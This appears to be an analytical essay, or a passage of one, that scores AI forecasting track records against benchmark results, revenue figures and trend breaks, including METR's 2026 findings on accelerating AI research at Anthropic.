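Only the first row has an agreed probability for each forecaster and an undisputed outcome. That result alone would raise an onlooker's probability that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster from 50% to 67%. Christiano could cancel that gain if about eight independent questions ended without a jump after he had said 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. Five of the other rows did end without a jump, as Christiano had expected, but he can't get credit for them without Yudkowsky's probabilities.

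## How have larger sets of AI forecasts done, on trend and at breaks?

Several groups have collected and graded far more AI forecasts than Christiano and Yudkowsky made. In some cases the forecasters projected the wrong trend, so their errors grew month by month, and in others they projected a reasonable trend but missed a jump.

### A jump on the last day

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to a proper scoring rule. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

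| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results on MATH and MMLU were far in the tails of the forecast distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but probably not the one on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid another forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit. The June 2022 score on MATH was already at about the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

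The MATH forecast missed a jump. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected it to rise 5.8 points, to 12.7%. The actual gain was 7.5 times as large. They had not expected a score just over 50% until 2025, so the result came three years early. Nearly all of the gain came from one Google model, Minerva, whose score Google published on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If Google had published it a day later, the best score at resolution would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high.

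Forecasters who had seen the jump did much better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. In his published reasoning, Steinhardt had thought that a few specific improvements might add 14 points on MATH. Most of them happened, though he forgot that the next models would train on more data as well as being bigger. Two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill, but they suggest that forecasters found it easier to adjust to the jump than to foresee it.

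### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 had known answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' lead |
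|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts would finish 6 bits ahead, or 64 to 1. But better language models contributed to all four, so the lead could be as low as about 2 bits. The experts' 8.6% for Olympiad gold is close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. Although the superforecasters forecast several months after Christiano did, he would have finished 1.8 bits ahead of them. That is a larger margin than the one bit by which he lost to Yudkowsky.

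On MATH, some of the superforecasters' error came from a jump that had already happened. In the tournament's initial stage, they put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% in 2024, apparently because many did not yet know about Minerva. They later raised their forecasts, but not by enough. Steinhardt suspected that some of the experts did better only because they had heard about Minerva in time.

The climate questions make the experts' lead on AI look less impressive. Direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, took out 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 and the experts' was 0.60. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but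 less accurate on climate. They may just have been more optimistic about their own subjects, rather than more knowledgeable about when progress would speed up.

Experts were about as accurate as superforecasters across all the resolved questions in their areas of expertise. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. Trend forecasts did well, but the mix of questions favoured them.

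In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy answer new questions roughly every month. Such a panel could show how quickly forecasters adjust after a break, which is difficult to learn from a single tournament.

### The yearly survey

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. It received answers from 421 people. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes. OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, in December 2024, and the starting scores below include its results where they had set a new record.

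| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain divided by forecast gain | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 | 86% |
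| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 77% |

On average, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the share that should have. The figure for OSWorld may be a little high, because Epoch AI corrected that outcome upwards from 66.3% after publication. However, more than a hundred ranges for the same outcome are not independent tests, since a single surprise could have made nearly all of them miss.

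The median forecast on FrontierMath was excellent, but it combined forecasts made before and after a jump. Within about a month of the benchmark's release, o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median among people who answered before o3 appeared was about 30% below the final value, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high, so the errors roughly cancelled. On Cybench, many forecasters seem not to have extended the trend at all. They reasoned that the tasks were hard, or that companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a test of hacking.

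The forecasters did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. Nearly half of that miss (on a logarithmic scale) came from a data error in the starting point. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times as much. The remaining factor of 1.40 came from growth, which was 4.8-fold when the forecast implied 3.4-fold. This part of the miss reflects a wrong trend, or possibly a break in one.

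The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area and raised its rating in the other three, for which the median forecasts of an increase had been 60%, 30% and 65%. These medians had an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

The AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, but most of its questions stay open until the end of December.

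### Forecasts from people who expected fast progress

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. For each quantity, it divided the actual pace of progress by the pace in the scenario. Overall, progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions, such as AI systems that book travel but struggle to find regular users, were roughly on schedule.

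The errors in this set are mostly errors of trend, and the summary figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within each category first, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. None of these figures comes from a proper scoring rule. The scenario described one path and did not give probabilities for the alternatives, so nobody can calculate how many bits it lost relative to a slower forecast.

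The graders found that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. If that pace continued, they expected the scenario's final acceleration to begin in late 2027 at the earliest and end by mid-2029. Ten months later, after METR reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule, so the scenario's predictions for 2026 may have been too slow.

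Some forecasts for 2026 also predicted too little progress. Ajeya Cotra, who had proposed the basket of benchmarks to Christiano and Yudkowsky, made predictions in mid-January. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* says that by early March her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could handle already seemed clearly too conservative. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In the summer she decided that this had been wrong, though on a closer look it was more ambiguous. By Mowshowitz's account, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

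Cotra graded her ten qualitative predictions five months early, so the result is biased towards early events, as are the first Metaculus date questions to resolve. Her forecast of task length is better evidence, because the measured length had passed her estimate with most of the year still to go.

### Jumps in level and changes in slope

So far "jump" has meant a sudden rise in the level of a measure. A trend can also break because the measure starts to rise faster, with no sudden step. Suppose the measure follows the line *a* + *bt* until time *t*₀, when its level jumps by *J* and its slope rises by *c*. Someone who keeps extending the old line will be wrong by

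*J* + *c*(*t* − *t*₀).

If only the level changed, the error stays at *J*, and the forecaster can eliminate it by starting from the latest value and keeping the old rate. If only the slope changed, the error starts small and grows every year, and the forecaster has to update the rate as well as the starting value. In AI Impacts' terms, a jump immediately puts the measure *J*/*b* years ahead, while a doubling of the slope puts it one year ahead after one year and five years ahead after five.

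The gradualist view is that crowded measures rarely jump, which still allows for changes in slope. A gradualist who forecasts by extending trends will do badly after such a change. For example, in her 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend on computing power, but she assumed that better algorithms would add about 30% a year to what that power could achieve. A later estimate was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7, and 200% to a factor of 243.

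METR's measure of task length, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), has had a similar change. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that the length of tasks AI completes half the time grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The doubling time therefore fell from 7.6 months to 3.6, and the logarithm of task length rose about 2.1 times as fast. After two years, a forecast at the old rate would be too low by a factor of 11, even if no single model had been far ahead of the one before it.

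That article also predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. In a November 2026 update, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI found both types of break, a one-off jump in level and faster progress, on three of four measures. These included its capabilities index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale. The jump came when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and reasoning models then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, an index of unusual programming problems, showed neither type of break. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning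 models, so a break would be hard to detect.

### Did progress at Anthropic double?

From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. The best public evidence for this speedup is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

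The index could have risen that much through a jump, a steeper slope or a mixture. It had been climbing by about 13.6 points a year when Mythos Preview, a model from a larger and more capable family than its predecessors, came out 5.8 points above the trend line, a jump equal to about five months of progress at that rate. The next model in the older Opus family was only one point above the same line. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outsiders' estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's own index, where the whole industry's trend had already become steeper in 2024. A model can therefore be a jump relative to its company's earlier models while still being on the industry's trend.

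If the slope had instead risen to the recent trend's 29 points a year, without a jump, the index would have risen the same 5.8 points above the old line in four or five months. At that stage, only later results can distinguish the two explanations. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace since. The unreleased models that Anthropic showed METR rule that out and raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

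On the scale that forecasters A and B used, growth is usually 0.5 a year and varies by about 0.1, so a year at 1.9 times the usual pace has growth of 0.95. It is fairer to give both forecasters the fat-tailed curve that suits a trend estimated from only five past changes, with B still moving 5% of the probability to much faster growth. B then leads by only 0.4 bits, compared with 7 bits if A uses a bell curve, which was never realistic. The 0.4-bit lead disappears at the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.5 times the usual pace, and grows to 4 bits at the upper end, 2.8 times. A doubling of pace is therefore weak evidence for the jump view unless the true figure is near the top of the range. It is also well short of the test that Christiano proposed to Yudkowsky, which required a year with four times as much change as any before it.

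### One acceleration or two?

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and is confident that the computing power used in training did not start to grow faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates AI's share of the acceleration at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, the trend may keep getting steeper, because better models would speed up the research that produces the next ones.

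The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests a less dramatic explanation, that Anthropic may have simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and then held steady. Anthropic's pace stayed the same until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. The industry as a whole never doubled its pace twice. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were still poor.

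METR says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, which is consistent with this explanation. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later years look fast by comparison. However, Anthropic's staff said in interviews that AI was helping them a great deal. In informal polls, users of its best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive, although METR considered these polls very weak evidence.

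If one method spread from OpenAI to Anthropic, the two accelerations share a cause, and a judge should not count them as two independent surprises for trend forecasters. The explanations also imply different forecasts for 2027. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, Anthropic's index should keep rising at roughly its present rate, whereas strong feedback from AI to AI research would make it rise faster. Anyone who favours one explanation could write down a probability distribution for the index now.

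Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky gave a probability for a doubling of pace at one company. METR heard that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, with little fully autonomous work. This fits one part of Christiano's story, since he expected imperfect AI to be useful well before AI could do everything. It is at most a small point in his favour, because Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile also allows for growth that speeds up before it becomes uncontrollable.

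### How economists do at recessions

Economists have a much longer record of forecasting across breaks. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers economic growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The consensus of private forecasters had predicted only five of the 153 recessions by April of the year before. Official forecasters did about as badly, and both groups also missed strong booms.

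Recessions made up about a tenth of the years in the sample, so a forecaster who predicted growth for every economy in every year would have been right about nine times out of ten. A trend forecast for an economy looks good in an average year, as it did for most of the questions in FRI's tournament.

Even the best forecasters look bad when they are scored only on the breaks, so missing 148 of 153 recessions does not by itself prove that the economists were incompetent. Their revisions are stronger evidence against them. As a recession approached, they lowered their forecasts a little at a time, and they still underestimated its depth until the year was almost over. If a forecaster uses all the available information, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision, so a long series of small cuts suggests that the first cuts should have been larger.

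AI forecasters have not consistently shown the same sluggishness. The survey's participants reacted slightly too strongly to o3, while the superforecasters reacted too weakly to Minerva. AI forecasters also have a different task from economists. An economy usually returns to something like its old growth rate after a recession, so an economist who waits for the trend to resume will often be right eventually. An AI forecaster who waited for the old trend to resume after the changes of slope in 2024 and 2025 would have fallen further behind every month.

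### What these scores would miss

Nearly all of these questions resolved on published results, so they partly measure when companies choose to publish. A difference of one day decided the MATH question, and Anthropic's unreleased models changed the apparent shape of its trend. A judge outside the company could not have scored that acceleration in October 2026 and still cannot fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

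Most of the benchmarks also use tasks that a computer can mark, which are the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to go beyond these with longer, more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff did not consider any of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A forecaster could predict every coding benchmark correctly and still know little about when AI will be able to choose a good research question.

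OpenAI's records of real work allow a rough check. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. At tenfold growth a year, it would have nearly quadrupled. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that real work is much messier than the benchmarks. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve,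 which would hide some of the progress.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, accepts that a model with a higher score is usually better, but denies that the scores measure how much better. If one more point sometimes means a trivial improvement and sometimes a huge one, a straight line on the graph could represent accelerating or slowing progress in what people care about. A claim that progress has doubled in pace then depends on the choice of index. This is less of a problem for scoring, because two forecasters can bet on the index whatever it means, but the winner has only shown that they predicted the index better.

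A set of questions also leaves out whatever its writers did not think to ask. The 2022 tournament had a question about Olympiad gold, but the many mathematical problems solved in 2026 went far beyond it. The AI Futures Project carefully graded its numerical predictions about computing power and benchmarks, but its scenario also includes claims about whether AI systems will have the goals their makers intend, which nobody can measure well.

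Short-term accuracy has so far revealed little about whose long-term forecasts are right. In FRI's tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. In the survey for 2025, people who expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone may expect a later date because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they expect fast progress but think benchmarks matter little. A year of benchmark results can only count against the first of these views.
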